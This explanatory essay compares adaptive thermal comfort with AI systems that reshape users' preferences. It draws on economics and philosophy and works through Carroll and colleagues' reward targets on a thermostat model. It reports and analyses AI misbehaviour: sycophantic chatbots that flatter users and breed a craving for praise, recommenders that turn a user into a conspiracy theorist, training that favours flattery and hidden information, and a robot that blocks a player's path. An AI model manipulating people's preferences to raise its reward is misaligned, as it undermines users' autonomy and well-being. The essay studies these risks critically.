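Temperature also has one main dimension, so a researcher can report that a worker's preferred temperature rose by 1.1 °C and compare this with other studies. Conlon and Schwardmann had to define two directions separately for each of their 30 problems and then convert the results to standard deviations. A person who discusses a quarrel with a chatbot may become more sure of herself, less willing to apologize and fonder of the chatbot at the same time, and there is no common unit for adding up these changes.

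A chatbot can write something different for each user, whereas a thermostat sends the same air to everyone in the room. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, list features that could strengthen the feedback between a system and its user. A chatbot can generate a new reply to each objection, infer a user's hopes or fears from how they describe a problem, and in some products remember those hopes or fears in later conversations. Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, since nobody has compared the size of the effects with those of social media feeds.

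Comfort research usually compares group averages, a method that is much less useful when a system adapts to individuals. Suppose a chatbot singled out 2% of its users, as the models trained by Williams and colleagues did, and moved each of their answers by one point on a seven-point scale. The average would change by 0.02 points. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 1.4 points, a study would need more than 75,000 people in each group to detect this reliably. A study would have a better chance if it looked for a small number of large changes rather than a shift in the average.

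The last difference concerns beliefs. They affect thermal comfort too, but the room's temperature limits how wrong they can be. A worker who is told that her cold office is warm will still feel cold. If a chatbot tells someone that she was right in a quarrel, nothing corrects her until she talks to the other person, and the results of Cheng and colleagues suggest that she will then be less inclined to start that conversation. If they do talk, though, she may change her mind in ten minutes, far faster than anyone gets used to a cold house.

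## Telling acceptable influence from unacceptable influence

A chatbot that leaves its user wanting more praise has changed her preferences, and so has a teacher who leaves a student wanting to read more novels. Most people would object to the chatbot and thank the teacher. Both create a want and then satisfy it, so that can't explain why people judge them differently. Economists and philosophers were arguing about what makes such influence acceptable long before anyone trained a system on user reactions.

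### Wants created by what satisfies them

In *The Affluent Society* (1958, revised 1998), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith attacked the idea that rich countries should keep producing more because people keep wanting more. He imagines demons that make a man crave silk shirts one day and chamber pots the next. Anyone who cared about the man would try to find him the goods. But if he had bred the demons himself, and every purchase stirred them up further, he might wonder whether he needed "more goods or fewer demons".

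Galbraith called this the *dependence effect*: as a society grows richer, the process that satisfies people's wants increasingly creates them too. This can happen passively, when people see what their neighbors have, or actively, through advertising, which cost about $110 billion in 1987. He concluded that we can't assume people are better off when an economy produces more, because the extra goods may only satisfy wants that their production created. In his view, a want can justify production even if its origins are frivolous or immoral, as long as the production didn't create it.

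The same argument applies to an office whose workers have come to prefer 26 °C because a controller kept it at that temperature. The operator can't justify choosing 26 °C by citing the workers' votes for "unchanged".

Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He agreed that people learn most of their wants from what others produce and enjoy, but denied that this makes the wants unimportant. He wrote that only the wants for food, shelter and sex are probably innate. He argued that Galbraith's reasoning would give literature little value, because nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, and schools deliberately give children a taste for them.

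The example shows that a want created by production need not be trivial, but a weaker version of Galbraith's point still holds. People who learn to read novels want more of them, just as people who learn to gamble want to gamble more. A defender of literature therefore has to give a reason for valuing it other than that it satisfies a want it created.

Hayek also argued that producers can influence what people want but can't determine it. Rival companies pull consumers in different directions, and even someone exposed to a single producer would soon learn from other people's example. He conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine wants, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

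Learning systems can weaken these protections without determining anyone's preferences. Workers in the same office have all spent the summer at 26 °C, so one another's example will confirm their new preference instead of correcting it. Someone who talks to a chatbot about a quarrel usually does so alone. She can switch to a rival chatbot, but it may have learned from similar ratings.

### Adapting to what is available

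Galbraith worried that wants grow with the supply of goods. In *Sour grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster took up the opposite problem, that people can stop wanting what they can't have. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If only the satisfaction of wants matters, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them, so his indifference can hardly justify keeping them from him.

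Elster calls preferences that form in this way *adaptive preferences*. The term is narrower than *adaptive comfort*, which also covers changes in behavior. An office worker who takes off her sweater on a hot day has adapted, but her preferences may not have changed.

Adaptation is most worrying when people get used to deprivation. The economist Amartya Sen rejected happiness and the satisfaction of desires as measures of well-being, because someone who is hungry, homeless and ill may have learned to "take pleasure in small mercies". Ingrid Robeyns quotes him in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*.

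The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2000), in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, describes women she met in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India. They were severely malnourished and their village had no reliable clean water, but they had apparently felt no anger about this and had not thought of themselves as malnourished. After a government program to raise their awareness, they began asking the local authorities for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They were also much less content, though they would not have chosen to go back.

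A system trained to reduce complaints would have learned to avoid anything like this program. Nussbaum concludes that a country shouldn't base its fundamental principles on whatever people happen to want. But she also rejects the opposite extreme, which she calls platonism, where people's desires count for nothing once somebody has worked out what is good for them. It matters to her that the women were glad of the change.

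Outsiders can easily be wrong about who has adapted. Robeyns quotes the philosopher Serene Khader's definition, under which a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, it formed in conditions that don't support her flourishing, and we don't think she would have formed it in conditions that do. Khader also warns observers against treating an external obstacle as a psychological one, misreading a trade-off, or failing to recognize a good life in an unfamiliar culture. For example, a woman who keeps her home at 15 °C may still hate the cold and be saving money for her daughter's education.

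Adaptation can also be rational. Suppose a runner injures her knee, takes up swimming because she has little choice, and after a year prefers it. She has a good reason to swim, and longing to run would only make her unhappy. Many adaptive preferences are therefore defensible if the test is whether the person approves of them on reflection, rather than whether a lack of options produced them. But it is hard to decide how much reflection to require. Hardly anyone could meet a standard of full information about the lives they didn't lead, yet a moment's thought may only confirm what a person has got used to.

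### Four tests

These debates suggest four tests for an influence that changes what someone wants.

- Consent: before the influence begins, she knows that it is likely to change what she wants, and how, and she freely agrees to it.
- Endorsement: after the change, and knowing how it came about, she judges on reflection that it was a good one.
- Means: the change comes about through reasons or her own experience, and not through deception or pressure.
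- Reversal: if she wants her old preference back, she can regain it with about as much time and effort as the change took.

Five cases show how the tests work. In the first, a small-scale version of Cool Biz, an employer announces that the office will be warmer this summer to save energy and that people will probably get used to it. In another office, the manager raises the set-point by 0.1 °C a week without telling anyone. A third office has a disconnected thermostat, which makes workers more tolerant of heat as long as they believe it works. In the fourth case, a pensioner can't afford to heat her home above 15 °C, and after several winters she no longer minds the cold. In the fifth, a chatbot praises its user so often that she comes to want more praise.

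| Case | Consent | Endorsement | Means | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced campaign | Passes for workers who agree | Possible | Passes, unless workers feel pressed to agree | Probably passes |
| Secret weekly drift | Fails | Possible | Disputed | Probably passes, once workers find out |
| Thermostat connected to nothing | Fails | Unlikely | Fails | Passes |
| Unaffordable heating | Fails | Possible | Fails if poverty counts as pressure | Passes only if she can get a warm home |
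| Chatbot's praise | Usually fails | Likely | Fails if the praise is insincere | Unknown |

The reversal test is the only one the fake thermostat clearly passes. An employer can undo its effect in a minute by telling the workers the truth, though they may be less trusting afterward. The campaign and the secret drift could produce the same temperatures and preferences, and only the consent test clearly distinguishes them.

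The tests fit the pensioner's case badly because nobody set out to change what she wants. Nobody deceived her, and there was nobody who could have asked for her consent. Khader's definition fits better because it depends on whether she would have come to accept 15 °C if she could have paid for heating.

#### Consent

Someone who agrees to an influence may later become a person who wouldn't have agreed. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat more healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If her first instruction is binding, she can no longer change her mind, but if she can cancel it at any time, it won't help her resist a craving. Making her wait a week or so to cancel would help, because a craving would usually pass in that time and a considered change of mind would not.

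Consent is also hard to apply to a shared room. If 80 of 100 workers agree to a warmer office, the other 20 have to work in it too. A vote may be a fair way to choose the temperature, but it doesn't mean those 20 have agreed to let their preferences change.

Requiring consent would rule out a lot of influence that most people approve of. Schoolchildren don't agree in advance to acquire a taste for poetry. *Constructive Alignment* gives other examples of deliberately shaping preferences, such as teaching tolerance and self-control and discouraging smoking. The women in Andhra Pradesh could hardly have asked for a program to make them discontented with conditions they considered normal. A lack of consent can't be enough to condemn an influence, although it means that whoever exerts the influence has more to justify.

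#### Endorsement

A person's approval of an influence may be a product of that influence. In another version of Alice's story, her assistant learned in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating badly without guilt and is truly satisfied. Carroll and colleagues point out that Alice, before she was influenced, might have found this outcome horrifying and the assistant manipulative.

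Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses a similar problem raised by the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman has been brought up to value obedience to her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she were more obedient. If the desires she endorses on reflection should guide her, she should try to get rid of her reluctance. But the reluctance seems to be more her own than the wish to obey. Colburn therefore requires independence as well as endorsement, meaning that the woman's reflection must be free of influences that prevent her from deciding for herself.

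It helps to ask whether people would have endorsed the opposite change just as readily. Workers who got used to 26 °C may be glad they did, but if workers who got used to 22 °C are equally glad, their approval is no reason to choose either temperature over the other. The judgment of people who have lived with both is more informative, so it matters that the women in Andhra Pradesh would not go back. But experience of both doesn't always settle the question, since Chinese migrants who had lived in both dry and humid regions still tended to prefer the humidity they grew up with.

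We would therefore learn little by asking a chatbot's user whether she is glad to have it, particularly if she has come to want its praise. Her answer would be more informative after she had used a candid chatbot for a few months, though by then her preferences might have adapted to the candid one instead.

#### Means

The fake thermostat works by deception, but it is harder to say whether the secret drift does. The manager tells no lies, and the workers come to like 26 °C by experiencing it. But he hides the change because he expects some of them would object if they knew.

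Colburn offers a more exact criterion. He calls an influence *covert* if it can explain a person's preference only while the explanation is hidden from her. In an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film, too briefly for the audience to notice, and people leave their seats wanting ice cream. If they learn what happened, they may find reasons of their own for wanting the ice cream or come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the advertisements no longer explain a preference that they sincerely hold.

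By this criterion the fake thermostat is covert, because workers who know about it no longer feel in control. The drift is secret but not covert. A worker could go on liking 26 °C after learning that she likes it only because the manager spent months getting her used to it. The announced campaign would have worked on her in the same way. This seems right, but the manager may still have wronged her by not asking. Colburn claims only that covert influence undermines people's independence, and he leaves open whether other kinds can too.

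Praise may not be covert either. In one experiment, warning labels didn't reduce a sycophantic chatbot's influence on its users, though the experiment didn't measure their desire for praise. If that desire also persists after users are told about it, disclosure will satisfy Colburn's criterion without protecting them.

A system can also influence people by choosing which true things to show them. A news recommender might show a reader accurate articles, but only ones that support one party. Each article gives her a reason, but the selection misleads her. The choice of words has a similar effect. *Constructive Alignment* cites experiments by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in which people favored a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read the equivalent death rate. Both descriptions are true, and a doctor has to use some wording, so the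 means test can't require that only reasons and experience affect the patient. At most, it can require the doctor not to choose the wording for its effect, or to give both figures.

#### Reversal

Preferences may change more easily in one direction than in the other, as Chinese migrants' adaptation to heated and unheated homes suggests. To see how this affects the test, suppose the gap between a person's preferred temperature and the room's shrinks by 20% of what remains each week in a warmer room, but by only 2% in a colder one (both rates are invented). Closing nine-tenths of the original gap would take her 11 weeks in the warmer room and 114 weeks in the colder one.

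At these rates, giving a family a warm home would fail the reversal test, because they would take more than two years to get used to the cold again. Leaving them to get used to the cold would pass, since a warm room would soon restore their old preference. The test gets these cases the wrong way round. Much of the influence people value most is hard to reverse. Adults can't easily forget how to read, and the women in Andhra Pradesh will probably never again be content with dirty water.

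Reversibility is more useful for deciding how cautiously to proceed. A company that doesn't know whether a change is good for its users can try an easily reversible one on many people and correct any mistake. If the change may be permanent, the company has a strong reason to start with a few volunteers.

Being able to go back is also of little use to someone who no longer wants to. A chatbot user can close the app whenever she likes, but this returns her to her old circumstances without restoring her old preferences. If she has come to need praise, she may expect it from her friends as well.

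### Two stories with the same structure

Carroll and colleagues use a pair of stories to argue that even plenty of data on what people want before and after each kind of influence may not be enough to build such tests into a system.

In one example, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In another, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out, which will energize her, or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energized, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. These match Bob's scores for seeing conspiracy theories and not seeing them. The system's actions also have the same effects in both cases, since Bob and Diana both return to their original state without further influence.

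Any rule based only on the scores and the effects of actions must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone. If they are right, no such rule can give the correct answer in both cases, however it weighs earlier preferences against later ones.

Some people will side with tired Diana, who may have good reasons for wanting to be left alone, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that nudging her could be paternalistic. But the argument holds as long as some pair of stories with the same structure calls for different verdicts.

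Three of the four tests give the same result for Bob and Diana on the information in the model. Both object beforehand, approve afterward, and return to their original preferences once the system stops. Only the means test can distinguish them, because Bob changes by coming to believe false stories and Diana by finding out how exercise makes her feel. The scores contain no information about truth or experience, which suggests that developers need to examine how a system changes people, as well as what those people want before and after.

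One objection is that the model leaves out too much. If it recorded that the conspiracy theories were false, or that Diana had hired the trainer, the two structures would no longer match. This is true, and such facts are easy to add for two short stories. But Carroll and colleagues reply that designers can't anticipate every relevant fact for a system that works in many settings, and that people's feedback won't reliably supply the missing ones. A social media feed may affect its users' hobbies, travel plans and politics, and each kind of influence raises different considerations.

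#### Roles and layers of preference

The scores don't reflect what each system is for. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems should meet standards that suit their social roles, and that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. This would help distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because clients expect a personal trainer to push them when they are reluctant, but users don't expect a recommender to convert them to conspiracy theories.

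Roles are less helpful for a general-purpose chatbot, because people use it for many things. Someone may want comfort after an argument with her sister and, an hour later, a frank opinion of her short story. Praise could be appropriate in the first conversation and harmful in the second. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose judging such systems by the ideal of a good assistant, but people may disagree about how much a good assistant should flatter a nervous writer.

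*Constructive Alignment* suggests another way to judge the praise. It divides preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values. The writer may crave praise but also want to improve and see herself as someone who can take criticism. If the chatbot strengthens the craving in a way that undermines her goal and her self-image, she can object for her own reasons, without an outsider deciding what is good for her.

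This works only while her goals and self-image stay the same. *Constructive Alignment* holds that preferences in every layer can change, including values. A chatbot she uses for years might therefore change the standards that would have led her to object to its praise.

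## Which of a person's changing preferences to optimize for

Tests of legitimacy can rule out some ways of changing a person, but a developer still has to give the system a number to maximize. If an occupant preferred 22 °C in May but prefers 25 °C in September, the same summer would score differently under each preference, and the developer has to choose which preference to use.

### When no policy is best by every preference

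Carroll and colleagues judge a policy by one cognitive state, θ, at a time. They add up the scores that the person would give to every step if they were in θ, including steps at which they are actually in another state. A decision problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy gets the highest total under every θ the person could reach.

The main example is Bob, whom a recommender can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Before the change, he scores the theories at −100 and inaction at 10. Afterward, he scores the theories at 100 and inaction at −100. These scores give the following totals over three steps.

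| Who judges all three steps | Never show the theories | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 30 | −300 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | −300 | 300 |

Original Bob doesn't want the theories even when he would enjoy them, while the conspiracy theorist wants them even when he would hate them. More data about Bob wouldn't help, because in the example we already know exactly what he would think in each state.

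The thermostat model is ambiguous in the same way. With k = 1, an occupant who prefers 22 °C would score a constant 22.5 °C highest, and one who has come to prefer 26 °C would score a constant 26.5 °C highest.

If original Bob thinks becoming a conspiracy theorist is truly terrible, he could lower his score for it to −1,000, which would outweigh the later gains over any short horizon. But the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, and original Bob could lower his again. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting and point out that the scores would never settle.

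Another reply is to treat Bob's state of mind as part of the state of the world and use one reward function that takes it into account. Whoever writes that function must still decide which of Bob's changing preferences to use when scoring each step. Once they have decided, an ordinary MDP can express that choice.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences to optimize for. In the formulas below, R_θ(t) is the score a person in state θ gives step t, θₜ is the person's actual state at that step, and Σ sums over the steps from 0 to H − 1. We can compare the eight using the thermostat example. The occupant starts out preferring 22 °C, each week's score is −(x − n)² + x, and her preference moves a fifth of the way toward the set-point each week. The horizon is ten weeks, without discounting. With the cooling off, the room would be at 30 °C.

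### Scoring by preferences as they change

*Real-time reward* uses the preference the person has at each step:

Σ R_θₜ(t)

The argument for using the preferences a person has at each moment is that whoever lives through a moment should judge it. Recommenders trained on clicks come close to doing this, as does TAMER, a method that trains an agent on a person's live feedback. The weakness is that the system can raise the total score by changing the person's preferences, as it does with Bob. This approach can go wrong even when it is clear what the person wants, as with the person who comes to rate moments more generously but would always rather the system left her alone.

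For the thermostat, the best plan starts 1.4 °C above the occupant's preference and ends 0.5 °C above it, because a late change in her preference has little time to improve her scores. She ends up preferring 23.9 °C. The plan scores about 5.5 points more than a constant 22.5 °C by her ratings at the time, but about 22 points less by her original preference. A defender of real-time reward can dismiss the second figure because the occupant no longer has that preference. But the first figure is meaningful only if scores from different times are on the same scale and can be added together, and philosophers dispute both assumptions.

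The steady rise calculated earlier, with no end date and a discount factor of 0.9, would take her preferred temperature past 36 °C within a year unless something outside the model stopped it.

*Myopic reward* maximizes only the current step and then starts afresh at the next one:

R_θₜ(t)

A myopic system, which ignores the future, can't gain from changing what people will want later. Most recommender systems in use pick items roughly this way. But myopic reward still favors clickbait, and retraining can give a system a longer horizon even though it looks myopic. A myopic system also treats whatever preferences a person already has as authoritative. It would leave the original Bob alone, but if Bob arrived as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories indefinitely. The myopic thermostat stays half a degree above the occupant's preference, and that preference reaches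 23 °C after ten weeks.

*Final reward* scores every step by the preference the person has at the end:

Σ R_θ_H(t)

People often judge an experience more accurately in hindsight, when they know more. But a system that optimizes for those later judgments can also change the preferences behind them. Even with a single step, its best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because he then judges the change as a conspiracy theorist and scores it at 100.

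The thermostat shows how far this can go. Suppose the controller picks one set-point for all ten weeks, D degrees above 22 °C. By the end, the occupant has closed all but 0.8¹⁰, or 0.1074, of the gap. Judged by her final preference, each week scores

−(0.1074 × D)² + 22 + D

This is highest when D = 1 / (2 × 0.1074²), or about 43 °C. The best set-point is therefore about 65 °C, and she ends up preferring about 61 °C. By her original preference, the penalty for discomfort in the first week alone would be about 1,900 points, but the total includes none of it. Each additional week multiplies the optimal D by about 1.56, because more time lets her adapt more fully. Nobody can adapt to 65 °C, but final reward has the same flaw at temperatures people can adapt to, because it doesn't count their discomfort while they adapt.

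The usual way of training chatbots on human comparisons resembles either myopic or final reward, depending on what counts as a step. If a step is a whole reply, training is myopic because it maximizes the rating of the next reply without regard to the rest of the conversation. If a step is a single word or word fragment, training resembles final reward because the rater judges all the steps after reading the last one. In that case, each word can help win over the rater. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why such training can produce flattery and answers that hide information.

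### Holding one preference fixed

*Initial reward* scores every step by the preference the person had at the start:

Σ R_θ₀(t)

Initial reward scores a system by the preferences the person had at the start. Later changes in the person don't alter the scoring, so the system may seem to have no reason to cause them. Everitt and colleagues follow this logic in proposing to score a recommender on what the user would have clicked before seeing its posts. A developer could also end up with initial reward by fitting a reward model to a user once and then training a chatbot to maximize it over long simulated conversations.

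The result can be lock-in, in which the system entrenches the preferences a person held at one time against later changes they might have welcomed. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot built for Charlie, who initially endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot encourages them because its reward model scores them highly, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Similarly, if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he recovers by chance.

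A system can also maintain lock-in by keeping people away from experiences that might change their preferences. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, a player initially cares only about delivering finished dishes, but delivering an onion to a pot would make her enjoy delivering onions too. A robot that maximizes her initial reward has a reason to block her way to the onions, even when her using one would help the team's score.

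The thermostat with the initial reward holds the room at 22.5 °C. Suppose the occupant spends a summer abroad and comes back preferring 25 °C. The thermostat still holds 22.5 °C, and her preference falls to 23.5 °C after four weeks and 22.8 °C after ten. If the developer asked for her preference again then, her answer would seem to confirm that the original score was right. This is why Carroll and colleagues doubt that periodic retraining would prevent lock-in.

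#### Parfit's poet

However, optimizing for initial reward doesn't always preserve the initial preference. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In their version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He doesn't pursue this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike the life.

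An assistant that optimizes initial reward, which judges every outcome by the preferences Derek starts with, should get him writing and keep him writing. Writing makes him stop wanting to write, and from then on he scores his life at −10 per step. Every optimal policy changes his preference, so initial reward creates an incentive for influence in the broad sense, even though the assistant doesn't change his preference in order to raise its score.

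One could defend the assistant by pointing out that Derek had already taken his unhappiness into account. But according to *Derek Parfit's Reasons and Persons* (2020), a collection edited by Andrea Sauchelli, Parfit argued in an appendix on theories of well-being that the desires a person actually has should not determine how well things would go for him in a life he isn't leading. If he was right, Derek's present ambition can't show that the poet's life would be good for him. It might still give the assistant a reason to help, since people can owe someone respect for his decisions as well as concern for his welfare. Initial reward will therefore be more attractive in this case to people who care mainly about decisions than to those who care mainly about welfare.

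In another example with the same structure, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant that serves his initial preference makes him anxious about dehydration until he aims for three. He now drinks two, as he originally wanted, but he scores this at −5, down from −1 before the assistant intervened, because he worries and is missing his new target.

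#### Choosing a preference to privilege

*Privileged reward* scores every step by one preference, θ*, that the designer considers correct:

Σ R_θ*(t)

A system could optimize for a preference the person may never hold. In a well-known proposal called coherent extrapolated volition, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested aiming for what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. More modest methods try to correct people's choices for known biases, such as the tendency to eat a donut after resolving not to.

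This target is fine if the designer picks the right θ*. But there is no agreed procedure for picking it, and behavior alone can't settle the question, because different combinations of preferences and biases can produce the same choices. Optimizing for a privileged preference can also change the person in unwelcome ways. For example, optimizing for Derek's ambition makes him the same unhappy poet as before.

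*Constructive Alignment* adds that choosing a time isn't enough, because a person's preferences have several layers at any one time. On a single afternoon, Derek might want both to be a poet and to stop writing. A designer who decided to follow his preferences as of that afternoon would still have to choose between the two.

### Using inaction as the standard

The last three targets refer to what would happen if the system did nothing, so they all depend on the choice of baseline.

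*Natural-shifts reward* scores each step by the preferences the person would have had by then without the system:

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) × R_θ(t)

This target allows for the ways people would change anyway, which should prevent lock-in. Farquhar and colleagues' method, which trains a system as if preferences developed independently of its actions, can be used to optimize for it. The target's drawback is that the way a person would naturally change may not be desirable. If Bob would have drifted into conspiracy theories on his own, the system would help him do so. The target can also lead to the same result as initial reward. Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone, so the assistant still pushes him into poetry.

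In summer, the thermostat would follow the preference the occupant would have developed in an uncooled room. The set-point starts at 22.5 °C and reaches 29.4 °C in the tenth week, when she still prefers about 27 °C. The gap between set-point and preference is larger in winter. Cooler rooms then save energy, so the best set-point is half a degree below the reference preference. If the unheated room would be at 8 °C, four weeks in it would leave her preferring 13.7 °C, so the controller sets 13.2 °C. But she has spent those weeks in a room that cooled gradually, and she still prefers about 19 °C.

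*Constrained real-time reward* uses the person's current preferences but allows only policies that leave their natural development unchanged:

maximize Σ R_θₜ(t), subject to P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop)

This was Carroll and colleagues' proposal, and it rules out influence by definition, but it also rules out nearly everything else. Every set-point affects what the occupant prefers the following week, so the only permitted policy is to leave the cooling off until the tenth week, when any change in her preference would come too late to count. In all five examples for which they list an optimal policy, that policy is inaction. A tutor or therapist working under this constraint would have to avoid changing what their students or clients want.

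*ParetoUD* is also new. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which means that a policy does at least as well as inaction by every preference the person could come to have:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total when θ scores every step. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD selects one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy does better by one preference without doing worse by another. ParetoUD is appealing because it permits beneficial influence without comparing the strength of different preferences. The closest precedent is the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's suggestion that a nudge is acceptable if the person approves of it both before and after.

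Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer cooking after becoming a cook and teaching after becoming a teacher, so it is ambiguous which preferences the assistant should optimize for. But Taylor would consider staying undecided the worst outcome in all three cases, so the assistant may encourage either career. Bob's preferences in his two states have nothing in common, so the only acceptable choice is inaction.

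ParetoUD leaves the thermostat slightly more choice. With the cooling off, the occupant could come to prefer 28.9 °C by the tenth week. By that preference, the ideal set-point would be 29.4 °C, and anything below about 28.9 °C would be worse than no cooling. If the controller has to choose one set-point for the whole period, ParetoUD limits it to between 28.9 and 29.4 °C, although she began by wanting 22 °C. Over fourteen weeks or more, ParetoUD would rule out cooling altogether because of a preference she would form only in an uncooled room.

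The eight targets give very different results for the same occupant and the same room.

| Target | Set-point, week 1 | Set-point, week 10 | Her preference afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 23.4 °C | 24.3 °C | 23.9 °C |
| Myopic | 22.5 °C | 23.4 °C | 23.0 °C |
| Final (one set-point) | 65.4 °C | 65.4 °C | 60.7 °C |
| Initial | 22.5 °C | 22.5 °C | 22.4 °C |
| Privileged, if the designer chooses 24 °C | 24.5 °C | 24.5 °C | 24.2 °C |
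| Natural shifts | 22.5 °C | 29.4 °C | 27.4 °C |
| Constrained real-time | 30.0 °C | 29.4 °C | 29.0 °C |
| ParetoUD (one set-point) | 28.9 to 29.4 °C | the same | 28.1 to 28.6 °C |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that every target either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use. They are still fairly hopeful, because people manage without a theory to help friends whose preferences change.

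#### Giving weight to several selves

Pettigrew has also proposed a compromise for people making decisions about their own future. They should take a weighted average of what their past, present and future selves value. A crude version for the thermostat gives a weight p to the original preference and 1 − p to the current one:

−p(x − 22)² − (1 − p)(x − n)² + x

However far ahead the controller plans, the room and the occupant's preference then settle at

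22 + 1/(2p)

With equal weights this is 23 °C, and with a weight of only 0.1 on the original preference it is 27 °C. Even a small weight on the original preference therefore stops the endless rise that real-time reward produced. Once the set-point matches her current preference, raising both further adds no penalty from the current preference but increases the penalty from the original one.

Somebody still has to choose p and keep to it. Carroll and colleagues object that reassessing the weights at every decision may make people's plans inconsistent. An operator who used equal weights but treated the occupant's latest preference as the "original" one each spring would raise the temperature by about another degree every year.

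### Comfort standards as choices of target

The committees that write comfort standards have faced the same choice for decades. A standard based on PMV uses something like a privileged target. Its reference is the average subject in Fanger's climate chamber, so an operator can't improve a building's rating by getting occupants used to its temperatures. This also protects people who have adapted to bad conditions, because a flat at 15 °C fails the standard for a tenant sitting in ordinary indoor clothes, even if the tenant has stopped minding the cold.

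The drawback is that those subjects' votes still define comfort for people with different histories, which is a mild form of lock-in. How much this matters depends on whether we trust the chamber experiments, which support a single reference, or the votes from naturally ventilated tropical offices, which don't.

The adaptive model instead relies on the votes of people who had already adapted to their buildings. In a building without air conditioning, this resembles natural-shifts reward, because the weather shapes occupants' preferences with little interference from any controller. But using the same line for an air-conditioned office would mean judging the room by preferences the workers might have formed without air conditioning. They could find the room too warm for the same reason as the occupant in the thermostat model.

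ASHRAE's committee also judged that adapted preferences stop being authoritative at some point, and it cut off the cool end of the adaptive line there. It could not have determined that point from the votes themselves.

Using indoor instead of outdoor temperature would make the problem worse. Office workers tend to feel neutral at close to the average temperature of their own building, so a standard based on their current votes would approve almost any temperature they had got used to. An end-of-season satisfaction survey has the same weakness as final reward, because people who have already adapted judge the weeks before they adapted.

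### Telling a change of mind from a noisy answer

Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer knows how a person's preferences change. In practice, a developer sees only that a person's answers have changed. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people's answers change when no system is trying to influence them.

In one study, people chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain, their number of dependent children and their history of violent crime. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so people wouldn't recognize them. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they changed their answer to the same comparison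 between 6% and 20% of the time, and did so more often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

People whose answers were relatively stable tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations. If people were getting tired and taking shortcuts, an AI system should follow their earlier, more careful answers. If they were working out what mattered to them, it should follow the later ones. The choices alone can't show which explanation is right, so Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well.

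The study also found that models trained on each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because no model can correctly predict two conflicting answers to the same question. Some of the apparent change in how people decide may also be statistical noise, since 60 answers are not many for estimating the importance of eight features. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a single round of questions is unreliable than that people's moral views changed within two weeks.

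How quickly a comfort controller should respond to an occupant's votes depends on why they vary. If they vary because she sometimes sleeps badly, the controller should average them over a long period. If she has changed her mind, that average will still reflect her old preference.

### Lock-in when the system keeps learning

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that continual updating, which may seem to cure lock-in, can also cause it. A system that learns from its users and then advises them may feed their own opinions back to them as if they were new evidence.

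Their mathematical model has one AI system and N − 1 users, all estimating the same unknown quantity. Each user takes private measurements and tells the AI her overall estimate. The AI combines the estimates and reports the result to everyone. The users treat this report as independent information, although it already contains what they told the AI, so they count their own evidence twice. The AI then carries their inflated confidence into its next report.

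Let λ₁ be how far the AI trusts each user and λ₂ how far each user trusts the AI, where 1 means trusting the other's estimate as much as one's own. If

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

the group becomes ever more confident and, with probability 1, fails to settle on the truth. Below the threshold, everybody eventually finds it. With 100 users, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold, and Qiu and colleagues call this a relatively weak condition. But it depends on the AI adding up its users' confidence. If the AI gave each of 100 users a weight of 0.01, the users would have to trust it more than themselves before the group went wrong.

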